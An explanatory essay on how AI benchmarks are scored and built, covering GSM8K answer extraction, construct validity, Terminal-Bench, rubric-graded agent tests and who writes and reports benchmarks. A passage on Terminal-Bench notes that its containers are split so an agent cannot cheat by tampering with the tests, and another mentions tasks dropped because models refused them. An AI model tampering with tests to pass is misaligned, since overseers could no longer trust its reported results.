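# Are AI benchmarks scientifically adequate? Who writes the questions, what they represent, and what they can show about safety

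## What is a benchmark, and how does a set of questions become a score?

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for turning a system's responses into a score. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks in public debate today test language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and a claim that one model beats another at mathematics or coding usually means that it scored higher on such a benchmark.

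Nearly every benchmark of this kind has the same parts. The items are the individual questions or tasks, and a prompt presents each one to the model with instructions. A scorer, which may be a short program, a person or a second language model, compares each response with an answer key and gives it a mark. The score is the average mark across all the items, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. People choose each of these parts, and a different choice can change the score even when the model stays the same.

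### From prompt to mark

An invented test item might read: "A school buys 24 desks at $45 each and 24 chairs at $15 each. How much does it spend?" The answer key lists 1440. The testing software adds instructions to the question, perhaps to work step by step and then write four hash signs followed by the final number. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems like this one. GSM8K is old and easy for the best current models, but papers from autumn 2026 still report scores on it.

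Suppose the model works out $1,080 for the desks and $360 for the chairs, adds them, and ends with four hash signs and "$1,440". A teacher would mark that correct, but a program might not, because it receives the reply as a string of characters. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) points out that under exact matching, "30000" does not equal "30,000" or "30000.00". The scorer therefore has to find the answer in the reply and standardize its format before comparing it with the key. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used free program for running benchmarks, includes two rules for finding the answer on GSM8K. Here is what each rule would do with four correct replies to the invented item.

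| How the reply ends | Strict rule: the number directly after the hash signs | Flexible rule: the last number in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hash signs, then 1440 | Right | Right |
| Hash signs, then $1,440 | No usable answer | Right |
| Hash signs, then 1440, then "Confidence: 95%" | Right | Wrong (takes 95) |
| "The school spends $1,440 on 24 sets." | No usable answer | Wrong (takes 24) |

*vSkipper* (2026), a paper on running models faster by skipping some of their layers, reports both kinds of failure on GSM8K. The strict rule could not use about a fifth of the original model's answers. The flexible rule misread about 3% of the answers from the layer-skipping version, which often added its confidence at the end. Skipping layers therefore appeared to lower the model's score by 5.53 percentage points under the flexible rule but raise it by 5.31 under the strict rule. A combined rule, strict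 where that worked and flexible otherwise, showed a loss of 3.26 points.

Number formats can also cause scoring errors. A German reply might give the total 1,440 as 1.440, and a scorer that treats the full stop as a decimal point gets 1.44. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found this error in a published scorer for the multilingual version of GSM8K.

The scoring method can change a model's score substantially. *zip2zip++* (2026) reports that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scores 37% on GSM8K under strict matching and 75% under flexible extraction. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that scoring by content raised one model's score by up to 77.1 percentage points over strict scoring. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern-matching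 scorers with more careful labels for 36 models on 15 tasks. Those labels agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. It found that Meta's Llama-3 70B put more than 60% of its answers to open-form maths problems in the wrong format, and that Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking because of the scorer.

The strict rule has some merit. A business that feeds a model's output into accounting software needs the number in the right place, and following a format is a useful skill in itself. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues grant this, but they object to mixing that skill into a score named after a different one. The models they tested were also fairly small, and larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors (Llama-3 70B was a conspicuous exception), so their results don't show that today's leading models fail this often.

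Scorers of this kind also make the opposite error of accepting bad solutions, because they check only the final number. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. A lucky guess of 1440 would earn the same mark as a full solution.

Marks become a score by plain averaging. If $m_i$ is 1 when the scorer accepts the response to item $i$ and 0 otherwise, then over $n$ items

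$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i.$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test items, so each one moves the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A problem that takes two steps counts as much as one that takes eight. A reply that the scorer could not parse gets a zero, and the average alone doesn't show whether a zero came from a parsing failure or a mistake in arithmetic.

### From concept to claim

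A benchmark question matters because it stands for something wider. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, illustrates this with GSM8K. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task that represents it is answering short word problems from grade-school mathematics. The metric is exact match with the stored final answer, a method that 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks use at least in part. The last step is a claim, for instance that one model reasons better than another.

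Each link can fail separately. The link between concept and task is imperfect because the word problems require careful reading and correct arithmetic as well as reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues therefore let their models use a calculator, but a tester who leaves it out will get a different score on the same benchmark. The score also depends on how much working a model writes out. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give only the final answer, its share of correct answers fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The formatting failures described above affect the link between task and metric. The strength of the last link depends on how much is claimed from the score. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but find the case much less clear when people treat the score as evidence about logical reasoning.

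The name for what is at stake here is construct validity: the degree to which a score is evidence about the concept that the benchmark's makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things that no one can observe directly, such as personality. There is an old dispute over whether validity belongs to a test or to a particular reading of its results. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take the second view and write it as a small formula,

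$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $A$ the further assumptions and $I$ the inference someone wants to draw. The bolder the inference, the more $A$ has to contain. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give a good example. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. It is weak evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The score is the same in both cases, and throwing it out because it cannot support the second claim would waste what it says about the first.

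Researchers check construct validity in several ways. Content validity is whether the items cover all the important aspects of the concept. GSM8K problems require nothing beyond early algebra and include no proofs, so the benchmark covers a narrow band of mathematical reasoning. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast other outcomes. GSM8K scores would have predictive validity for invoicing if models that scored higher went on to make fewer mistakes in invoices.

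Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other tests of the same concept, such as a second set of word problems by different writers. Discriminant validity means that the score does not simply follow tests of something else. The discriminant validity of the strict version of GSM8K looks doubtful. When *zip2zip++* compressed the text that Phi-3.5-mini processes, the model's strict GSM8K scores dropped steeply, and it also did worse on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The strict score probably partly measured how well the model followed the template.

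### How shared tests came to organise the field

AI researchers did not always rely on benchmarks. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language researchers, senior members of the field recall a small community around a few American institutions. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded work without requiring specific results, and people judged quality largely through personal acquaintance. The field's own promises weakened this arrangement. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After years of disappointment and funding cuts, DARPA needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress.

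Its answer, in the late 1980s, was the Common Task Framework. Everyone worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and the score came from data the builders had not seen. In the same period, a graduate student named David Aha created the UCI repository, where anyone could download datasets. Splitting data into training and testing parts was already an old practice, as Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. The novelty was reusing the same datasets as benchmarks, which made results from different laboratories comparable.

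Benchmarking worked well enough that researchers now judge a new technique largely by whether it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for this norm. They cite protein structure prediction as its greatest success so far. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predict the structure of proteins, which had far outperformed all earlier methods on CASP, a long-running benchmark competition.

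### The objection to general benchmarks

By then the names of benchmarks had grown more ambitious. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers were treating a small set of influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The rooms contain small and rather odd collections, and a last door labelled "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

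Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is finite and is assembled by particular people at a particular time from the material they can get, while general ability has no such boundary. No theory of vision or language determines which tasks a test of general ability should include, so whoever builds the test must decide. Two of their examples are ImageNet, a large set of photographs labeled from a fixed list of object categories, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English-language tasks. A better score on either shows improvement on that collection, but calling it progress in seeing or understanding in general takes a further argument that the collection cannot provide. Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to tie benchmarks to specific tasks and to add other methods, such as audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately search for a system's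 failures.

Pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand, and the same mathematics applies to test items, so finiteness alone is a weak objection to benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for a score to estimate how a model would do on the rest of a population of items: the model must not have trained on the test items, the items must be independent random draws from that population, and there must be enough of them. But for GSM8K, the population is at most the further problems that the same writers would have produced under the same instructions. General ability has no population to draw from, because nobody has a list of its tasks or a process that generates them. I think this part of the objection holds, and making the benchmark bigger does not answer it.

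The best reply to Raji and colleagues is Salaudeen and colleagues' observation that when a new training method raises scores across several benchmarks, it tends to raise performance on a new, real-world task as well. If so, a narrow test can be informative about wider ability even though nobody sampled its questions from a wider population. Anyone who uses a particular test to make a claim about wider ability has to show how informative that test is, with convergent and predictive evidence.

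Much of today's criticism of benchmarks starts from this paper. Bean and colleagues based their review on its definition of a benchmark, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) begins its account with the same definition.

### Who relies on the scores

The argument matters more because people other than researchers use the scores. Branford and Kraft list engineers who decide what to change in a model, buyers who choose one for a particular job, operators and regulators who judge whether it is ready for use, and journalists who report on the state of AI. The European Union's AI Act also includes benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

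These groups need different things from benchmark scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use scores. All three groups found benchmarks helpful for comparing models. In research, a better score was often enough, and one interviewee said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published. People responsible for releasing models to customers were more cautious. A low score could stop a release, but a high score did not guarantee one, and many built their own tests. The sample is small and entirely from the United States, so it is weak evidence of how common each practice is. One policy researcher said that informing policy requires understanding what a system can do in absolute terms, while a ranking shows only how it compares with other systems.

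## Are benchmarks only questions with stored answers?

GSM8K pairs each question with a stored answer, a format that suits tasks with one result that anyone can check. Critics object that researchers also use this format for matters that have no such result, including safety. AI researchers became good at raising scores on test sets, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly. The critics say researchers now treat harm and prejudice the same way, by collecting a few thousand samples and averaging the results. Academic disciplines are devoted to studying how prejudice works in human societies, so a few thousand samples seem like weak evidence of how an AI system will behave in a society.

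The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, a 2024 news investigation, describes a benchmark made of questions with stored answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subject areas, one of which is called "Moral scenarios". Each question in that area describes two acts, and the model has to say whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards as of 2020. In one question, the narrator puts a gerbil in the oven for 35 minutes and, separately, takes a knife to school. The stored answer is that both acts are wrong.

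The gerbil is an easy case, but the knife is harder because the narrator might be a cookery student. A person judging the case would want to ask, but the model can't, and the item doesn't give enough context to tell. The answer has no consequences, and the key holds only one answer, so disagreement among people about the knife doesn't affect the score. Emily Bender, a linguist and one of Raji's co-authors, told The Markup that people misread the test when they take correct answers as a sign that a model has learned good values. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar complaint about the excitement when GPT-4 passed the bar exam, saying that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

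The same article describes two tests without stored answers, both already popular in 2024. On Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the beginning of an innocent-looking sentence and measures how often the continuation is abusive. Supporting the critique would therefore require counting how many benchmarks do use stored answers.

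### What benchmarks looked like up to 2024

For their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Bean and colleagues checked the automated screening by hand on 50 papers and found that it had wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged in the review.

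The reviewers recorded how each benchmark collects responses, scores them and selects its items. Most benchmarks mix several methods, so the percentages overlap.

| | At least in part | Exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | | |
| Exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a stored answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |
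| **Response** | | |
| Free text | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| A few words | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured format, such as a data file | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| **Selection of items** | | |
| Targeted: chosen to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| By criterion: filtered from a larger set by rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: whatever was easy to obtain | 39.3% | 12.3% |
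| Random, from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The critics were right about scoring, since exact matching was the main method and very few benchmarks relied on human or model judgement alone. They were less accurate about the questions, because free text was more common than multiple choice.

Reuse helped the format persist. Benchmark makers wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of benchmarks, took items from earlier benchmarks for 42.6% and from human exams and other existing sources for 38.2%, and used language models to generate items for 31.2%. Only a third of the benchmarks (33.6%) had a single source, and 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark. Borrowed items also still reflect the purpose they were written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with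 by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain request into a working database query. Partly real tasks, such as handling real people's shopping requests on a mock website, appeared in 32.3%, and 36.9% used representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. In one benchmark of this kind, the model reads invented conversations and identifies what each speaker believes.

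The papers also gave little evidence of what their scores meant. About half (53.4%) argued that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 35.2% compared it with similar benchmarks, and 32.4% made comparisons with human performance. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just 23 papers made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which for a medical benchmark could mean comparing a model's exam answers with its usefulness to doctors at work. Bean and colleagues put the share at 31.2%, but their appendix shows that most of these were benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic.

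Some of these figures are firmer than others. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of cases in which the two agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Random answering would give 0 and complete agreement gives 1. The average over 30 questions was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that means two reviewers giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

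The reviewers' agreement was good on response format (0.707) and fair on the source of items (0.561) and the scoring method (0.512). It was close to chance on how the makers had selected their items (0.122) and how realistic the tasks were (0.146), so the figure of under 10% for real-world tasks is uncertain. In answer to a different question, the reviewers called 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves, more than a quarter of the total, but realistic benchmarks are a minority on either count. Agreement was lowest (0.073) on whether a paper defined its concept at all, so the finding that 78.2% did deserves little weight. The reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions they found were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

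### What developers report now

Bean and colleagues reviewed no papers from after 2024 and left out tests that AI companies released without peer review. Developers' announcements have changed a good deal since then, and many of the tests in them now involve agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps instead of writing a single reply.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) surveys 39 model releases by six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026 and finds that 34 of them reported a result on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a computer's command line. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes a November 2026 launch whose comparison table included tests of business automation, long office projects, and whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Individual tasks have become long. OpenAI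 says its GPT-6 Astra model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, combines nine benchmarks into a single index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 35% of the weight to three benchmarks that require short, checkable answers. The other 65% goes to agent tasks and to written work that judges mark against a list of requirements. None of the nine is multiple choice, though as recently as June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a weight of 6% to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

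LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have memorised the answers in training. This does little to address the critique, because a new question with a stored answer leaves out as much dialogue and context as an old one.

### How an agent benchmark works

An agent task in Terminal-Bench is very different from a quiz question. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill et al., 2026) introduced version 2.0 with 89 tasks, each with its own environment, human-written solution, and set of tests. The current version, 4.0, has 66 tasks.

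To start a trial, the testing software sets up a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that holds the files and programs for the task, and gives the agent a written instruction. The agent types a command, reads the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It can use the internet, but its instructions prohibit looking for solutions to the task. Its output might be a database, a computer-checked proof, an engineering design or a musical score. When the agent finishes, the software copies the output to a second container and runs the tests there. The Terminal-Bench team separated the two containers to make it harder for an agent to cheat, for instance by tampering with the tests.

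| | GSM8K | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,319 test items | 66 tasks |
| What the model receives | A word problem | An instruction and a working computer |
| What it can do | Write one reply | Run commands, see what happens and try again, for up to 8 hours |
| What the scorer checks | The final number | The files that exist at the end |
| What counts as success | A match with the stored answer | Passing the tests that came with the task |
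| Upkeep | A fixed set of questions | Maintainers repair, remove and add tasks |

Checking the end result is much less rigid than matching a stored answer, since two agents can take quite different routes and both pass. It also means that a score no longer describes the model alone, because an agent needs time and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 20 percentage points between harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.4. The gap closed with a longer time limit, because the slower harness had been running out of time on tasks it could solve. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a flat limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely reach.

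### Who defines success

Someone still has to write each task and decide what counts as solving it. Terminal-Bench uses tests instead of an answer key, and the tests can be wrong too. Buchanan and colleagues audited version 2.0, which had already gone through human review and deliberate attempts to cheat it, and found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. In 57% of those, the tests did not match the instruction given to the agent.

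One faulty task asked agents to speed up a database query. Its tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the original instruction left out this requirement. An agent that added an index, a standard way to make searches faster, would have changed the file and failed. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and repaired versions of the benchmark. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958, but some agents moved by as many as three places. Buchanan had helped to create the benchmark, so the audit is a good example of maintainers publishing their own mistakes. The Terminal-Bench team has continued to correct the benchmark, fixing 19 tasks and removing eight for version 4.0.

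Task writers also decide what the benchmark leaves out. In its call for contributions to version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team accepted any realistic and valuable command-line task that a program could verify, and aimed for a set on which the best models would succeed at most 30% of the time. The leading models scored about 34% on the first release. Because the writers were looking for tasks that models fail, such scores show which model is ahead but don't measure what share of ordinary work a model can do. *TerminalWorld* (2026) makes a related objection, that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' actual work.

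Of the 26 public coding benchmarks in the *SLR-Eval* survey, 24 specify the required behaviour in advance and check whether the agent's work achieves it. The other two include questions about existing code or reviews of it. None of the 26, at least in its public documentation, has tasks that require the agent to judge whether the requirement is a good idea, although experienced engineers spend much of their time making that judgement.

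### Marking work that has no single answer

*SLR-Eval* is meant to test this missing skill using a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies one at a time. Its 58 tasks come from real design proposals for open-source software. One proposal concerns Kubernetes, which assigns programs to the machines in a cluster. Suppose two jobs each need four processors at once, and the cluster has only four. If the system gives each job two, both wait forever for the rest. The proposal was meant to prevent this, but expert reviewers noticed that its method could still end in the same deadlock.

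An agent receives the original proposal and has to find the flaws and suggest changes. Three language models then judge its suggestions against what the human experts said at the time, using 1,726 criteria across all the tasks. The best agent scored 0.447 out of 1, and every agent missed 35.6% of the criteria. This grading takes far more judgement than matching a number, but the experts' discussion still serves as the answer key. An agent that finds a real flaw the experts missed gets neither credit nor a penalty, a sensible compromise because the makers had no reliable way to mark such findings. The low scores show how much of the experts' criticism the agents missed, but they may understate how much useful criticism the agents produced.

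The rubric also records only what the experts eventually agreed on. When competent people would weigh the same considerations differently, someone has to choose whose view counts, and that choice can change which model wins. AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in the Artificial Analysis index, uses both a rubric and head-to-head comparisons by model judges. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often, while another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored slightly higher in the head-to-head ranking, 1,800 points to 1,785. The gap is small, but a buyer who cares most about meeting requirements could reasonably pick a different model from one who cares most about the overall impression.

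### How much of the critique survives

Newer benchmarks have improved most in the context they provide. AA-Briefcase gives an agent far more of it than any multiple-choice item does. Its projects contain thousands of source files, including emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and the agent has to work out which ones matter.

AutomationBench, by the software company Zapier, also scores some of the consequences of an agent's actions. It places the agent in simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives and can also have guardrails, which are conditions that are true at the start and that the agent must not break. Under Artificial Analysis's scoring, an agent that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task, however many objectives it completed. This penalizes an agent that does the job but causes damage along the way, provided that the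 task's writer foresaw the damage.

Dialogue is still mostly missing. In AA-Briefcase, the agent is instructed that it cannot contact the user and should write down any assumptions it makes, whereas a human consultant with an unclear brief would phone the client. The June version of the index gave 14% of its weight to τ³-Bench Banking, which belongs to a family of conversational tests in which a model serves a simulated customer. Version 5.0.1 has no test of that kind because of the choice of benchmarks, not because of a technical obstacle.

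Benchmarks have changed least in how they handle disagreement about what is right. A vote or a panel of judges can record different opinions, but averaging them into a final score hides the disagreement. Pass-or-fail tests don't record these differences. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because models sometimes refused them. That was reasonable for a benchmark of technical skill, but it meant that nobody had to decide whether the refusals were justified, which would matter for a judgement about safety.

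The critique no longer describes how leading developers measure coding and office work, but it fits their reporting on social harms much better. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists older tests used in recent releases. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still included MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, in announcements in February and March 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that February, the only bias benchmark on the list was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes with one stored answer each.

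## Who writes the questions, and who decides which results are shown?

Academic researchers wrote BBQ, and Anthropic decided to report a score on it when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6. Often, one group chooses a benchmark's questions and correct answers and a company with a model to sell chooses which scores to announce, but companies increasingly do both.

### Where questions come from

Researchers can write the questions themselves. This takes time but little money, and they know exactly what they want to test. But a few people with similar training will probably think of similar questions.

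Crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, can write far more items than a research team can. OpenAI hired freelancers to write GSM8K. The work is cheap partly because conditions are poor. Branford and Kraft describe low and unstable pay, isolation and psychological distress. Workers paid per item also have good reason to find a formula the client accepts and repeat it, so a large set may have much less variety than its size suggests. The workers' backgrounds also influence which answers go into the answer key.

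Questions written by experts cost much more. The research group Epoch AI had professional mathematicians write FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that it paid $300 to $1,000 per problem and between $400,000 and $2 million in total. High fees didn't prevent mistakes, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

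The cost of experts also affects which questions they write. If mathematicians had to read every proof that a model produced, each test would be slow and expensive, so benchmark makers prefer problems that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Most of them ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, because a program can check one even when nobody knows how to find it. The collection therefore leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch acknowledges that it leaves out a great many important questions, and adds that AI may turn out to be especially good at the kind of problem that remains.

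Organisers can also invite the public to submit questions and pay prizes for the best, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. This saves on fees, but the organisers have to check many questions from strangers, and the contributors choose the topics. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are on mathematics and 9% on the humanities and social sciences. The open call only partly explains this split, because the organisers wanted an emphasis on mathematics.

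Existing exams are nearly free and come with answers that people have already checked, but they cover only subjects where people set exams with definite answers. That year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, was the benchmark developers reported most widely in 2025. Baack and colleagues found it in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks tested mathematics at least in part.

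Language models can write any number of questions at almost no cost, but a model may write questions that suit it. Researchers have run a few experiments on questions written by models. Most of the other distortions are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of their size.

### Does a model do better on its own questions?

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven language models each write a mathematics benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark, including the answer keys. They then tested all seven models on every benchmark. Some of the sets were harder than others, so they compared each model's score with the group's average. If $s$ is the model's score and $\bar{s}$ the average, the bias is

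$$B = \frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{s_{\text{human}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{human}}},$$

where "own" refers to the benchmark that the model wrote and "human" to an established one that people wrote. Suppose the group averages 60% on both. A model that gets 60% on the human benchmark and 66% on its own has a bias of 0.1. The actual average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

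Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this effect to errors in the answer keys (67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding) and the rest to the choice of questions and the style of the wording. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key is likely to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the scorer then marks the wrong answer as correct. The shares are approximate because the study used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, in place of the human annotators needed to separate the causes properly.

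Checking the answer keys should therefore remove much of the bias. Yuan and colleagues had the models reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on a key, and they gave less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the rest. The results' correlation with those on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Translation tests need a judge but no answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write 200 texts in each of several languages, including Bemba and Aymara, which have relatively little training text. All three models translated the texts into English. In one version of the experiment, an independent program scored the translations, and in the other, the model that had written the texts scored them. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models'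 tests, averaged over four languages. With three models, the largest possible gain is two places.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, independent program scores | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and judges the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Each model came first on average when it did both jobs. Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, the maker of Gemini, trace part of the advantage to repetitive writing. Gemini repeated the same phrases again and again in 22.3% of its texts, and a model translated its own repetitive text better than its rivals did. The effect is probably smaller in English and other languages where models write more varied text, but Xu and colleagues couldn't measure it well there because all three models translated almost perfectly.

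*SemVerBench* (2026) found no significant advantage for models on questions proposed by their own company's models. It tests whether models understand the rules that software uses to pick compatible versions of its components. Each company's models answered 60 questions proposed by that company's models and 120 proposed by other companies' models. Gemini got 70.0% of its own questions right and 83.9% of the others. GPT-4.1 did about ten points better on its own, but with so few questions that could easily be chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage. The subject may also matter, because a program can work out which versions satisfy a rule, so the answer key doesn't have to come from a model.

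Together, the experiments suggest that letting a model write questions is much less risky when a different system or a person supplies the answers and does the marking.

### Who makes the benchmarks that developers report?

Companies that build models also write benchmarks, and they have a commercial interest in the scores. To find out how common this is, Baack and colleagues collected all 231 benchmarks named in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 and looked up where each benchmark's authors worked. The releases came from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

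| Authors' affiliation | All benchmarks | Benchmarks published in 2025 | Published in 2025 and reported by Western developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% | 64.5% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% | 27.9% |
| Non-profit | 10.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone reported scores on ten benchmarks it created.

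Baack and colleagues interpret the growing industry share as a decline in independent benchmarks. The evidence for a trend is weaker than the evidence for the overall share, because all the announcements date from a single year. A company can report its own new benchmark on the day it publishes it, while an academic benchmark may need months to attract attention. The sample includes older benchmarks only if developers were still using them in 2025. These effects could explain some of the apparent shift towards industry. The percentages are also based on authors rather than benchmarks, so a paper with hundreds of authors affects them far more than a paper with three.

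The choice of which scores to announce may matter more than who wrote the questions. Of the total, 146 benchmarks (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. If two equally good models each lead on ten of 20 benchmarks, and each developer announces only the ten on which its model leads, every published number is correct and both models look like the best available. Baack and colleagues didn't have the unpublished scores, so they can't tell how often developers leave out bad results. There are also innocent reasons for the variety. For example, a speech model needs different tests from a coding model.

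Developers also decide what to call the ability that a benchmark tests. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but developers labelled it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes presented it as a test of reasoning. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Developers usually put such results in longer technical documents, which Baack and colleagues left out because they wanted to study what companies tell the general public.

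A developer can even choose which model to run on each benchmark. Branford and Kraft quote an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores.

Independent testers can solve part of this problem by giving every model the same tests, as Artificial Analysis does. But some testers are more independent than others. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both companies were its customers. A firm that sells training data to a developer has a financial reason to design tests on which that developer does well. The paper makes this argument about incentives but doesn't measure any actual favouritism.

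Public voting doesn't remove the developers' influence either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that proprietary models received between 54.3% and 70.1% of the data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous replies. With more data, a developer can learn more about what the site's users ask and which answers they like, and adapt its models accordingly.

### How concentrated is the writing of benchmarks?

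Most benchmarks also come from a few countries. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) analysed 134 public benchmarks in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* and estimated that the United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of benchmark output. Google ranked first among institutions.

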